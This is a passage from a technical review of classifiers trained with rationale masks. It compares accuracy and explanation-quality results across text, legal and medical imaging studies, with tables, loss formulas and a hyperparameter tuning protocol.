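The rationale loss compares the classifier's score for the correct class on the words people marked with its scores on randomly chosen words from the same text. With two random selections, equal scores give a loss of log 3 = 1.10. A score of 2 on the marked words and 0 on each random selection lowers the loss to 0.24. The loss does not use the explanations, so the classifier cannot lower it by learning to manipulate LIME.

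Resck and colleagues chose the weights with an algorithm called NISE, which takes two models already on the front and finds the weights that give them equal total loss. For example, if their classification and rationale losses are (0.30, 1.20) and (0.50, 0.40), the weights are $w_1$ = 0.8 and $w_2$ = 0.2, and both totals are 0.48. Training with those weights then finds a better compromise between the two models if one exists. Repeating this in the widest gaps spreads the models along the front and avoids runs with weights that give nearly identical results.

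NISE can recover the whole front only if the losses are convex, so Resck and colleagues froze the language models and trained only the final layer. This also made each run fast and repeatable. They used DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, two small language models, and TF-IDF, an older method based on word counts. The data were 13,749 social media posts labelled as hate speech or normal, 1,800 movie reviews and 16,330 tweets labelled by sentiment.

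The main search produced 30 versions of DistilBERT on the hate speech data. The version trained only to classify was 84.8% accurate. The version with the most plausible explanations was 0.8 points less accurate, but its agreement with human rationales, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, was 1.1 points higher. The table shows the change from the original model for every main combination, using LIME as the explainer. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher values are better for both faithfulness measures.

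| Data and model | $w_1$ | Accuracy, points | Agreement, points | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech, BERT-Mini | 0.29 | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Hate speech, TF-IDF | 0.002 | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movies, DistilBERT | 0.12 | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Movies, BERT-Mini | 0.26 | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
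| Movies, TF-IDF | 0.09 | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | 0.64 | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tweets, BERT-Mini | 0.19 | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets, TF-IDF | 0.42 | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Agreement rose in all nine cases, and accuracy fell in four. The useful weight λ ranged from 0.002 to 0.64, so it did not transfer between datasets, even with the same method and loss.

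Most of the gains are small, and they are probably overstated because Resck and colleagues picked these models by hand from their results on the test data. Accuracy on movie reviews changes in multiples of 0.28 points, or one review in 360, so a change of +0.28 probably means one more correct answer. The gain in agreement also depends on the explainer. For the same DistilBERT model on tweets, agreement rose by 1.32 points with LIME and 4.79 with SHAP.

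Resck and colleagues also compared their method with BERT-HateXplain, which trains attention weights to match human rationales. They swept the weight of its attention loss from 0.001 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. On a three-class version of the hate speech data, the chosen BERT-HateXplain model had higher accuracy (67.47% vs. 66.54%), while their own model had higher agreement (73.02% vs. 72.00%). BERT-HateXplain produced a less regular curve, which they attribute to randomness in its training.

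The DistilBERT models were also tested on a different collection of hateful tweets. The chosen model, which had lost 0.8 points on the original data, gained 0.47 points on the new data. Another model lost 3.64 points on the original data but gained 1.32 on the new data. A front drawn only from the original test set would have shown the losses but not the gains.

A search over jointly trained masks should not rely on weighted sums alone, because the losses are not convex and weighted sums can miss parts of the front, as Ramirez and colleagues later stressed. It also needs several runs per point, because training is random. Dai and Goebel (2026) fixed target selection rates instead of relying on weights alone. For three sizes of vision transformer, they plotted accuracy at targets from 5% to 75%, with ten runs per point.

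Any front chosen on validation data also needs to be checked on new data. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) studies how a front changes between validation and test data. Some models reach the validation front partly by luck, and another model may beat them on every measure on the test data.

### Failures and how to recognise them

When a mask keeps almost everything, its selection rate is near 100%, and masked and unmasked accuracy are almost the same. When Paranjape and colleagues trained the size threshold together with the mask, the threshold rose until the penalty disappeared, and the mask kept 99% of the sentences in movie reviews. The model's task score on validation data was 89.9, compared with 86.5 for their sparse model.

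A mask that keeps nothing has a selection rate near zero, and the classifier's accuracy equals the share of the most common class. The average rate can hide masks that keep everything or nothing. If the mask keeps all of one input in five and none of the others, the average is a plausible 20%. A histogram of the rate for individual inputs reveals the problem.

A mask that dims every word evenly can also have a normal average, so a penalty or multiplier based on the mean won't correct it. A histogram of the mask values shows one peak in the middle instead of peaks at 0 and 1. Bastings and colleagues' penalty on non-zero values avoids the problem, because a word multiplied by 0.2 is penalized as much as a word kept in full.

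A λ tuned on a single random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) may suit only that seed, and this is visible only if someone repeats the training with other seeds. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment* notes that the best settings for one baseline varied a lot between seeds. Jain and colleagues describe Lei and colleagues' method as high-variance and sensitive to its settings, and report that its masks can collapse to keeping all of the text or none of it.

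Seed variation also makes small accuracy losses hard to detect. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. With five runs of each model, the difference in average accuracy between a masked model and its baseline has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5) = 0.95 points, so a true loss of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.67 points.

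### A tuning protocol

1. **Set the tolerated accuracy loss before training any masked model.** State it in points of masked accuracy below the full-input baseline, and decide how small a mask must be to be useful. Setting the tolerance afterwards makes it easy to accept whatever the sweep happens to produce.

2. **Train the baseline with at least five seeds.** If the variation is too large to detect the tolerated loss, plan more runs or accept a less precise answer.

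3. **Sweep widely.** Divide each mask term by input length or by its maximum, then try λ = 0 and values from 0.001 to 10, a factor of ten apart. Add values where the selection rate changes quickly. If it jumps over the desired range, switch to a Lagrange multiplier and sweep target rates instead, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%.

4. **Repeat every setting with at least three seeds.** Keep the collapsed runs in the results. A setting that works twice and collapses once is not equivalent to one that works three times.

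5. **Choose on validation data.** Take the smallest mask whose average accuracy loss is within the tolerance, after checking the histograms. If overlap with human annotations will be a reported result, leave it out of this choice.

6. **Retrain the chosen setting with new seeds and measure it once on the test data.** If no setting meets the tolerance, report that instead of raising it.

7. **Report the whole curve.** Plot masked accuracy against the selection rate actually reached, with a point for every run and a line for the baseline. A reader with a different tolerance can then choose a different point.

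## What text classification experiments show

Published scores for text classifiers trained with a mask range from slightly above the full-input baseline to almost 16 points below it. The difference depends partly on how much text is removed, but also on the training method, the task and how the system cuts the text at test time. The best systems from 2025 show no clear loss.

### Short texts, 2019

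Bastings and colleagues tested HardKuma, their method for masks with exact zeros and ones, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences have five labels from very negative to very positive. One recurrent network selected words, and another classified the sentence from those words alone. With about 40% of the text, test accuracy was 45.84%, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that received every word. The same design trained with REINFORCE, the noisier method, reached only 42.22%. Because HardKuma did better with only 40% of the words, at least 3.6 points of the REINFORCE model's shortfall came from how it was trained, not from how much text it had.

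Bastings and colleagues say that HardKuma reaches full-text performance at this selection rate, which is true on the validation data. On the test data, it scored 1.6 points lower, about twice the 0.8-point spread they report for the baseline.

The dataset also labels the sentiment of individual words, which made it possible to check the masks without human rationales. When the mask kept about a quarter of the text, a large share of the dropped words were neutral, and HardKuma dropped relatively more neutral words than the REINFORCE model did.

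A second experiment tested whether a classifier could decide if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To compare the sentences, the baseline links every word in one to every word in the other, and HardKuma set most of these links to exactly zero. With 8.5% of the links left, accuracy was only slightly lower, at 85.5% compared with 86.5% for the baseline. The remaining links can still involve many of the words. A 14-word sentence and an 8-word sentence have 112 possible links, and nine or ten of them are enough to connect every word of the shorter sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the classifier can stay accurate when it uses only a few words.

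On beer reviews, where the task is to predict a rating, using the full text gave the lowest error. HardKuma had a lower error than REINFORCE when both selected similar amounts of text, and the difference shrank as they selected more. The words HardKuma selected also agreed better with human annotations. For appearance, 98.1% of them were inside the annotated passages, compared with 94.8% for REINFORCE. For smell, the figures were 96.8% and 95.1%.

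### Five longer tasks, 2020

Paranjape and colleagues used longer texts and BERT, and selected whole sentences. The table gives their test scores on five ERASER tasks. Each score is the mean weighted F1 over five seeds. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies | BoolQ | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 89.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 | 65.6 | 52.1 |
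| Mask without a size penalty | 82.8 | 60.1 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 43.0 |
| Mask with a size penalty | 83.1 | 59.7 | 78.6 | 62.5 | 38.9 |
| Size penalty above a threshold | 83.3 | 61.7 | 81.8 | 63.7 | 44.7 |
| Sparse prior | 84.7 | 62.1 | 84.0 | 65.2 | 46.3 |
| Human marks on 25% of training examples | 88.8 | 66.4 | 85.4 | 63.4 | 46.7 |
| Human-marked sentences only | 91.8 | 76.6 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 71.7 |

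The sparse prior was the best of the four methods trained on labels alone. It scored an average of 4.5 points below the full-input model, with losses ranging from 0.4 to 7.0 points. Paranjape and colleagues reported that the loss was at most 10% of the full-input score, but on Evidence Inference it was 11%.

The model in the second row, trained without a size penalty, scored 6.7 points below the full-input baseline on FEVER and 12.8 below it on Movies. This is surprising, because without the penalty, training doesn't push the selector to drop anything, so the model should score about as well as the baseline. It probably scored lower because the system passes only a fixed share of top-ranked sentences to the predictor at test time, such as 20% on FEVER and 40% on Movies. Paranjape and colleagues introduce this fixed budget to compare their methods fairly, and they include the model without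 a penalty among those methods.

The paper doesn't state outright that the budget applied to the model without a penalty, but other results suggest it did. In a separate experiment on validation data, two models that kept 96% to 99% of the sentences scored 89.0 and 88.5 on FEVER, and 89.9 and 91.0 on Movies. On the same data, the model without a penalty scored 83.0 on FEVER and 81.5 on Movies, far too low for a model that received nearly all the sentences.

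The model without a penalty probably trained on nearly complete texts and then had to classify texts from a fifth of their sentences, so its score reflects the architecture, the missing sentences and the sudden change in input together. Subtracting one row from another therefore does not show that the two-network architecture lowers the FEVER score by 6.7 points or that the sparse prior restores 1.9 of them. Models with a penalty trained on shorter texts, closer to those they were tested on, which may explain part of their advantage. Paranjape and colleagues suggest instead that the sparsity terms reduce overfitting. That is possible, but the change in input would lead to the same result. The plain size penalty also did worse than no penalty on MultiRC and Evidence Inference, and only the two methods with a target size did better than no penalty on all five tasks.

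The models that kept nearly all the text give a better estimate of the architecture's effect on performance. On the validation data, they scored 1.5 to 2.0 points below the full-input model on FEVER and 1.9 to 3.0 points above it on Movies. Most of the loss on FEVER therefore seems to come from cutting the text. Separating the two effects properly would require testing every trained model twice, once with all the sentences and once with the fixed share.

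Short inputs don't have to reduce accuracy. On all five tasks, a model trained and tested on only the human-marked sentences was more accurate than the full-input model, by 2.3 points on FEVER and by about 20 on BoolQ and Evidence Inference. Some of this advantage may exist because the annotators knew the answer when they chose the sentences, but the result suggests that the masked models lost accuracy by keeping the wrong sentences.

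One published error shows how this happens. A reviewer of *Babe: Pig in the City* praises the first Babe film at length, mentions the sequel's good reviews and then explains why the sequel is disappointing. The mask kept sentences of praise, and the predictor classified the review as positive. A classifier given the full text might make the same mistake, but its input would at least include the complaints.

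Implementation choices also affect how much masking lowers the score. When Paranjape and colleagues replaced their random masks with ones drawn from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which HardKuma also uses, scores rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points on FEVER and Movies. A different model that masked words instead of sentences scored 93.5 on Movies and 65.6 on MultiRC with the sparse prior, compared with 84.0 and 62.1 in the table. The paper doesn't report a full-input score for that model, so it is unknown how much masking lowered its scores.

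### Adding human marks to a quarter of the data

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that human marks on 25% of the training examples can close the gap to the full-input model on most tasks. The table supports this for FEVER and MultiRC, where the remaining gaps are 0.7 and 0.4 points. The gap on Movies is still 5.6 points. They also count BoolQ as a match, but the BoolQ score fell to 2.2 points below the full-input model.

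The model's rationales agreed better with human ones on every dataset. The span-overlap score, which counts a predicted span as correct if it overlaps a human one by at least 10%, rose from 45.5 to 66.6 on FEVER, from 24.3 to 54.4 on MultiRC, and from 16.5 to 32.3 on BoolQ, even though the BoolQ predictions got worse. It rose less on Movies, from 39.6 to 43.4, and on Evidence Inference, from 10.0 to 13.3.

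The scientific articles in Evidence Inference are too long for BERT, so a word-matching step first picked one passage from each. Only 51.8% of these passages contained any human-marked evidence, and no mask could recover evidence that had been left out. A pipeline that trained an evidence finder and a classifier separately, with human marks on all the training data and a language model for scientific text, scored 70.8, which is 18.7 points above the full-input baseline that read only the selected passage. When a long document must be shortened before the selector reads it, the shortening can reduce accuracy more than the mask does.

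### Keeping the full text for the prediction, 2025

The loss from missing sentences disappears if the classifier reads the full text and the mask only explains its prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, do this with one transformer, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP). In a single pass, it outputs the class probabilities and a separate mask for each class. Each mask has the same form as in MaRC, their post hoc method, which tends to keep or remove neighbouring words together.

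During training, the system uses the mask for the true class c to make two altered texts, one with the kept words and one with the removed words, and runs both through the same network. With one true class per text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\log p(c \mid x) + 5\left[-\log p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}) + \max\left(0,\, p(c \mid x_{\text{removed}}) - \alpha\right)\right] + 3\,\Omega$$

where α is a small probability and Ω penalises large or scattered masks. The first term trains the classifier on the full text. The bracket changes only the masks: the network gets no training in how to classify the altered texts, so it can't adapt its predictions to its own masks. This removes the cause of interlocking.

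The mask terms in the loss could affect classification performance, although Brinner and Zarrieß say that the design leaves it unaffected. The masks and the class probabilities come from the same layers, so the mask terms change weights that the classifier uses. The mask terms also have larger multipliers than the classification term.

Their experiments, however, showed no loss. They used movie reviews and INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from papers on invasion biology, each labelled with one or more of ten hypotheses. In the table, agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve against human annotations, and higher is better in every column. The first two rows show results for explanations of the same standard classifier, produced after training.

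| System | INAS, class F1 | INAS, agreement | INAS, compreh. | Movies, class F1 | Movies, agreement | Movies, compreh. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier with MaRC | 77.6 | 0.366 | 0.459 | 96.5 | 0.428 | 0.478 |
| Standard classifier with Shapley sampling | 77.6 | 0.309 | 0.587 | 96.5 | 0.442 | 0.827 |
| Selector and predictor | 75.3 | 0.272 | 0.367 | 93.0 | 0.516 | 0.210 |
| The same, with a second predictor on the removed words | 70.3 | 0.287 | 0.472 | 95.5 | 0.458 | 0.354 |
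| A2R | 65.4 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 95.5 | 0.474 | 0.320 |
| A2R with added noise | 61.8 | 0.258 | 0.408 | 95.0 | 0.483 | 0.338 |
| RTP | 77.7 | 0.445 | 0.697 | 97.5 | 0.567 | 0.851 |

Brinner and Zarrieß attribute RTP's small gains over the standard classifier to variation between training runs. This is sensible because a one-point gain on the movie reviews is probably only about two more reviews classified correctly. All the movie scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test set of about 200 reviews.

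The older joint designs lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on movies and 2.3 to 15.8 on INAS. The losses on INAS may be larger partly because these systems make one mask for all classes, although an abstract can address several hypotheses. INAS is also small, and scores on it vary a lot between runs. A fifth joint method in the comparison, CAR, makes a mask for each class, but the paper reports no classification score for it.

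RTP's agreement scores are a little too high. Brinner and Zarrieß chose which saved version of each model to test partly by its agreement with human annotations on the validation data, so the annotations influenced the result even though the loss never used them. The comprehensiveness scores also favour RTP, because its loss directly penalises a high probability on the removed words. Most of the other systems, including Shapley sampling, had no such term. Shapley sampling still came close to RTP on movies, but it needs hundreds of passes through the classifier for each text, while RTP needs one. Training RTP does take additional passes and more epochs.

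On sufficiency, where lower is better, RTP tied for the best score on movies, at −0.029. On INAS it scored 0.088, worse than Shapley sampling at −0.012 and the basic selector and predictor at −0.052. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that a few strongly predictive words scattered through a text are the quickest way to recover the prediction, and that RTP is less suited to picking them because it tends to select long phrases.

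### A different objective for the selector, 2025

*Breaking Free from MMI* keeps the older design, in which the predictor receives only the selected words, but changes the selector's training objective. The selector is usually trained to choose the words that give the predictor the most information about the label. This is called the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, and in practice it means minimising the predictor's cross-entropy.

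Under this objective, each further piece of evidence lowers the loss by less, as in the three-signal problem. Once a selector has found "the food is very delicious", it gains little from adding "and I like it very much". The paper demonstrates this on a trained predictor by replacing some of the human-marked words in each review with random words from the rest of the text. Accuracy and cross-entropy improved quickly until about 60% of the words were human-marked, and slowly after that. A selector that is 60% right therefore gets only a weak training signal to correct the remaining 40%.

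The replacement, called N2R, scores a selection by the length of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{selector}} = -\log \lVert \operatorname{Enc}(m \odot x) \rVert_2 + \Omega(m)$$

where Ω keeps the selection rate near a target and discourages scattered words. The predictor still trains on cross-entropy, and the two networks take turns. The reasoning is that a trained network responds strongly to inputs that resemble what it has learned and weakly to everything else. A tiny network with one layer shows the idea:

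$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (1,0,0,0)\,W = (1,1,1), \qquad (0,0,0,1)\,W = (0,0,0)$$

The layer outputs a vector of length √3 for the first input and ignores the second. In the experiment with replaced words, the vector's length kept growing as the share of genuine evidence rose, and grew faster near the end. The paper also proves that the length grows in proportion to the evidence if every useful dimension of the input contributes equally, an assumption that may not hold in practice, according to the paper.

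The table compares N2R with the basic method, which is Lei and colleagues' design trained with MMI. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy, then token F1 against human rationales. GRU is a type of recurrent network.

| Data, encoder and approximate selection rate | Full input, accuracy | Basic method | N2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, GRU, 15% | not reported | 78.2 / 66.5 | 82.3 / 72.7 |
| Beer aroma, GRU, 15% | not reported | 81.7 / 65.8 | 86.9 / 68.7 |
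| Hotel service, GRU, 15% | not reported | 96.5 / 46.8 | 97.4 / 48.6 |
| Hotel cleanliness, GRU, 15% | not reported | 97.2 / 35.6 | 97.4 / 39.8 |
| Beer appearance, BERT, 10% | 93.0 | 91.5 / 25.2 | 93.5 / 49.9 |
| Beer aroma, BERT, 10% | 91.6 | 84.0 / 32.0 | 91.0 / 57.6 |
| Movie reviews, GRU, 20% | 86.4 | not reported / 24.1 | 88.4 / 37.4 |

N2R did at least as well as the basic method on every reported measure. Only the last three rows can be used to check whether masking hurts performance, because the others have no full-input baseline. In those rows, N2R was 0.5 points above the baseline, 0.6 below and 2.0 above. With five runs per model and the reported spreads, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.4, 2.1 and 1.4 points. No loss is visible, but a two-point loss could have gone undetected.

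Accuracies around 80% on the beer reviews are also weak evidence of skill, because most of the reviews used to measure them are positive. The models trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but for appearance, 76% of the validation reviews and 923 of the 936 annotated reviews are positive. A program that always answered "positive" would score 76% on the validation set and 98.6% on the annotated set.

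Token F1 also depends on the selection rate. People marked 18.5% of the words in the appearance reviews, so a perfect selector limited to 10% of the words could find only about half of them and would have an F1 of about 70. The BERT scores therefore look worse than the GRU scores partly because the BERT models kept less text.

Using the new term alongside cross-entropy, rather than in place of it, raised the GRU's F1 further on all four datasets, to 75.2, 71.3, 49.5 and 40.4. The two objectives complement each other because cross-entropy gives a strong signal early in training and the vector's length gives one later.

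The paper also includes smaller tests on images and graphs. In photographs of water birds and land birds, N2R was 86.5% accurate with about 16% of the pixels, compared with 85.0% for the full-input classifier and 81.3% for the basic method. N2R's gain over the full-input classifier is more than three standard errors, clearer than any such gain in the text results. In an example photograph of a water bird, the basic method selected a large part of the water but little of the bird. On a set of artificial graphs, N2R scored 96.0% and the basic method 95.2%, again without a full-input baseline.

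### The comparison with Llama

*Breaking Free from MMI* also compares N2R with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from 2024. One version of Llama received two worked examples in its prompt, and another was fine-tuned on the class labels. The comparison uses token F1, and the paper reports no classification accuracy for Llama.

| Data | N2R | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
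| Beer appearance | 72.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 |
| Beer aroma | 68.7 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Hotel service | 48.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

Part of the difference comes from how much text each model selected. N2R kept about 15% of each text, while Llama could quote any amount. The published precision and recall imply that the fine-tuned model quoted about 10% of the words in the appearance reviews and 5% to 6% in the hotel reviews. Its precision was higher than N2R's on all four datasets, most clearly on hotel service (77.3% compared with 42.8%), but its recall was always lower. The models might rank differently if they selected the same amount of text.

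The two kinds of rationale also mean different things. N2R's predictor receives only the selected words, whereas Llama receives the whole review and generates a label and a quotation, and nothing ensures that the label depended on the quotation. The comparison provides little evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B.

### Automatic scores and legal experts, 2026

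Most of these studies evaluate rationales by overlap with marked words or by changes in the model's confidence. Namazov and colleagues asked whether a lawyer would accept such rationales as reasons. In their experiments, the classifier reads the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the court found a violation.

Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations in an earlier benchmark were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided them. Accuracy on such labels partly measures how well a model recognises inadmissible cases. The researchers built a new dataset and trained on a balanced part of it, with 1,573 cases in each class. Their classifier, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, reached an F1 of 0.77.

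They then applied two post hoc methods, MaRC and ISR, which do not affect the classifier's accuracy. ISR scores the words of each case in seven ways, including attention, LIME and random order, and keeps the scoring whose masked input changes the model's output most. The table includes attention and random selection for comparison. Higher is better in the first two columns. The third column gives the classifier's F1 when it receives only the rationale.

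| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from the rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores, but the classifier's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58 when it had only MaRC's rationales. Attention did no better than chance on either faithfulness measure, but its rationales preserved almost all of the F1. A third kind of test removed each method's top-ranked words from all the data and retrained the classifier. Attention did best there too, and ISR beat MaRC. The choice of score could therefore reverse which method looks better. The paper's summary that the rationales had strong faithfulness scores fits MaRC much better than ISR, whose sufficiency was barely above random.

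In the human evaluation, one legal expert marked the relevant facts in ten cases. A second expert saw only the text extracted by the first expert, MaRC and ISR, and judged whether each rationale supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to infer one. MaRC's rationales met neither criterion in seven cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. With only ten cases and one judge, MaRC's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

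Many rationales failed because they were fragments such as "stated that, based", or strings of dates and paragraph numbers. The human expert chose 91 passages, totaling 3,959 tokens, made up of whole paragraphs that kept the order of events. MaRC selected more text, 5,183 tokens, but split it into 168 pieces.

These failures have two possible causes. The classifier may rely on words with no legal meaning, in which case the fragments accurately explain a bad model. Or the extraction may cut good evidence in the wrong place, since the second expert noted that key terms sometimes lay just outside the selected words. Extending every fragment to the full sentence and asking the expert again would help distinguish the two. Joint training alone would not solve either problem, because the usual mask terms reward short, continuous selections that predict the label, and a selection can meet those criteria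 without being a complete reason.

Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They used three open models from 2023 and 2024 and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest kappa was 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71), from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 when judging whether a rationale was enough to infer a violation. The highest kappa for judging whether a rationale supported a violation was 0.29, and its interval included zero.

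## What image and medical imaging experiments show

In image experiments, training with a mask has changed accuracy by anything from a loss of more than eight points to a small gain. The share of pixels removed predicts the loss poorly. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a classifier can still work with half of them missing if the gaps are evenly scattered, but removing one whole object can make an image impossible to classify.

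### Spatial Attention Noise Masking

Formby and colleagues report baseline, unmasked and masked accuracy on five datasets for their system, Spatial Attention Noise Masking (SANM). Its selector is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to capture overall content and then enlarges it to recover detail. The U-Net outputs a mask value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. SANM blends each pixel with noise matched to the image's mean and spread, using more noise where the mask value is lower. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, then classifies both the noisy copy and the original.

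The loss is the sum of five terms, each with a weight of 1:

- the cross-entropy on the masked image;
- the cross-entropy on the original image;
- a sparsity term, which compares the mask values with a target distribution;
- a smoothness term, the average squared difference between neighbouring mask values;
- a consistency term, the average squared difference between the embeddings of the two images.

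For the sparsity term, the system takes the mask values of each image and finds the beta distribution with the same mean and variance. Beta distributions cover the numbers from 0 to 1 and have two shape parameters, here a and b. The penalty is the divergence from a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{Beta}(a, b)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Beta}(0.2, 0.5)\right)$$

The target has a mean of 0.29 (0.2 / 0.7). About 51% of its values are below 0.1 and 10% are above 0.9. The other 39% are in between, so even a mask that met the target exactly would leave many pixels partly visible. Formby and colleagues want some intermediate values to give soft edges.

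The penalty is much higher for dimming an image than for keeping too much of it. A mask with the target average of 0.29 but a standard deviation of 0.1, which dims the whole image fairly evenly, has a penalty of about 1.5. A nearly binary mask that keeps half the image, with a = b = 0.2, has a penalty of 0.40. This may be why the masks on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.2 million photographs, had an average value of about 0.5 instead of 0.29.

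The three medical datasets in the table are parts of RadImageNet, a collection of scans. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, and images in all the other datasets are 224 pixels wide.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Baseline | Unmasked | Masked | Baseline minus masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 75.47% | 73.81% | 67.04% | 8.43 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% | 2.20 |
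| Lung CT | 152,000 | 6 | 71.95% | 71.20% | 71.22% | 0.73 |
| Brain MRI | 44,000 | 10 | 88.16% | 87.07% | 86.02% | 2.14 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 297,000 | 13 | 95.80% | 95.80% | 95.24% | 0.56 |

On lung CT, accuracy was almost identical with and without the mask, so the small loss came from joint training, not the missing pixels. On ultrasound, the loss was small partly because the mask needed to remove little. Formby and colleagues found that the black background of these scans already satisfied the sparsity term, and the masks often kept the whole central part of the scan. If 60% of a scan is black, a selector can come close to the target average without hiding any of the patient. The ultrasound result therefore doesn't show that a small region is enough for a diagnosis.

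A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors when the baseline is very accurate. On ultrasound, the mask raised the error rate from 4.20% to 4.76%, a relative increase of 13%. On ImageNet-1k, accuracy fell by four times as many percentage points, but errors increased by only 7%.

### What the sparsity term costs

Formby and colleagues retrained the system on CIFAR-100 without some of the loss terms. The insertion area measures how quickly confidence returns as pixels are restored in the order given by the mask, and higher is better.

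| Loss terms | Unmasked accuracy | Masked accuracy | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 73.81% | 67.19% | 61.06% |
| No sparsity | 74.92% | 74.92% | 27.35% |
| No smoothness | 74.60% | 67.33% | 58.88% |
| No consistency | 72.98% | 65.26% | 59.16% |
| No masked classification | 72.63% | 61.26% | 58.61% |
| Classification terms only | 75.00% | 75.03% | 27.81% |

(The full system's masked accuracy differs slightly from the 67.04% in the main results, although its unmasked accuracy is the same. New random noise at each evaluation would explain this.)

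Adding the sparsity term raised the insertion area by 33.7 points but lowered masked accuracy by 7.7 points, a 31% increase in errors. Unmasked accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Formby and colleagues conclude that the full loss gives the best balance, with faithful explanations "without sacrificing predictive performance". That is roughly true of the unmasked predictions but not of the masked ones, which are the predictions that the mask explains. Their discussion of the results does acknowledge a trade-off.

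The experiment also can't show that the balance is the best available, because each term was either absent or had a weight of 1, and finding the best balance would require a sweep over other weights. A sparsity weight of 0.3 might have kept most of the gain in insertion area with half the loss in accuracy, or it might have produced white masks.

According to the paper, the smoothness term improves accuracy and the masks, but both accuracies were slightly higher without it. These differences are under a point and may be due to chance, since variation between seeds was not reported. The masked classification term had a clearer effect, adding 5.9 points to masked accuracy. Without it, the insertion area was still 58.61%, so matching the embeddings of the masked and original images was almost enough to train the selector which parts of the image to select.

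The masks explained the unmasked predictions about as well as Occlusion, a simple post hoc method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in confidence. Formby and colleagues compared the two on 500 ImageNet images. The insertion areas were nearly equal, at 57.46% for the masks and 57.20% for Occlusion. The deletion area, where lower is better, was 16.01% for the masks and 18.66% for Occlusion. Comparing the masked and unmasked predictions for an image also shows whether the kept region was enough to produce the same label. If the predictions differ, something outside that region affected the unmasked one.

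### Images with new backgrounds

Formby and colleagues also cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto ten scenes, including a desert, a beach and a city.

| Test images | Baseline | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet-1k | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| New backgrounds | 57.23% | 57.31% | 59.97% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.98% | 1.87% | 2.09% |

The masked model was 2.20 points less accurate than the baseline on ordinary photographs and 2.74 points more accurate on new backgrounds. If these differences carried over to real use, the mask would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 45% of images had unfamiliar backgrounds. Without the mask, the jointly trained classifier was as accurate as the baseline on new backgrounds, so the gain came from hiding part of the background at test time. Joint training did not make the classifier itself noticeably less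 dependent on the background.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs, such as one of a dragonfly on a patterned chair, chosen because they mislead classifiers. The masked model's advantage of 0.11 percentage points amounts to about eight photographs, which is no evidence of greater robustness.

### Scattered pixels and dimmed pixels

High masked accuracy at a given selection rate is weak evidence that the selector found the right pixels, because a mask that explains nothing can also preserve accuracy. In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) trained a small vision transformer on images with an evenly spaced grid of pixels blacked out. With half the pixels of each ImageNet image left, accuracy fell by only 0.56 points, compared with 2.20 points for a learned mask that kept about half of each image.

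To avoid scattered masks, P2P divides each image into about 100 regions of similar pixels, and its selector keeps or removes each region as a whole. At test time, P2P raises the permitted mask size in steps until the classifier is confident enough, so easy images get smaller masks than hard ones. Using a fixed mask size equal to the average of these sizes gave lower accuracy.

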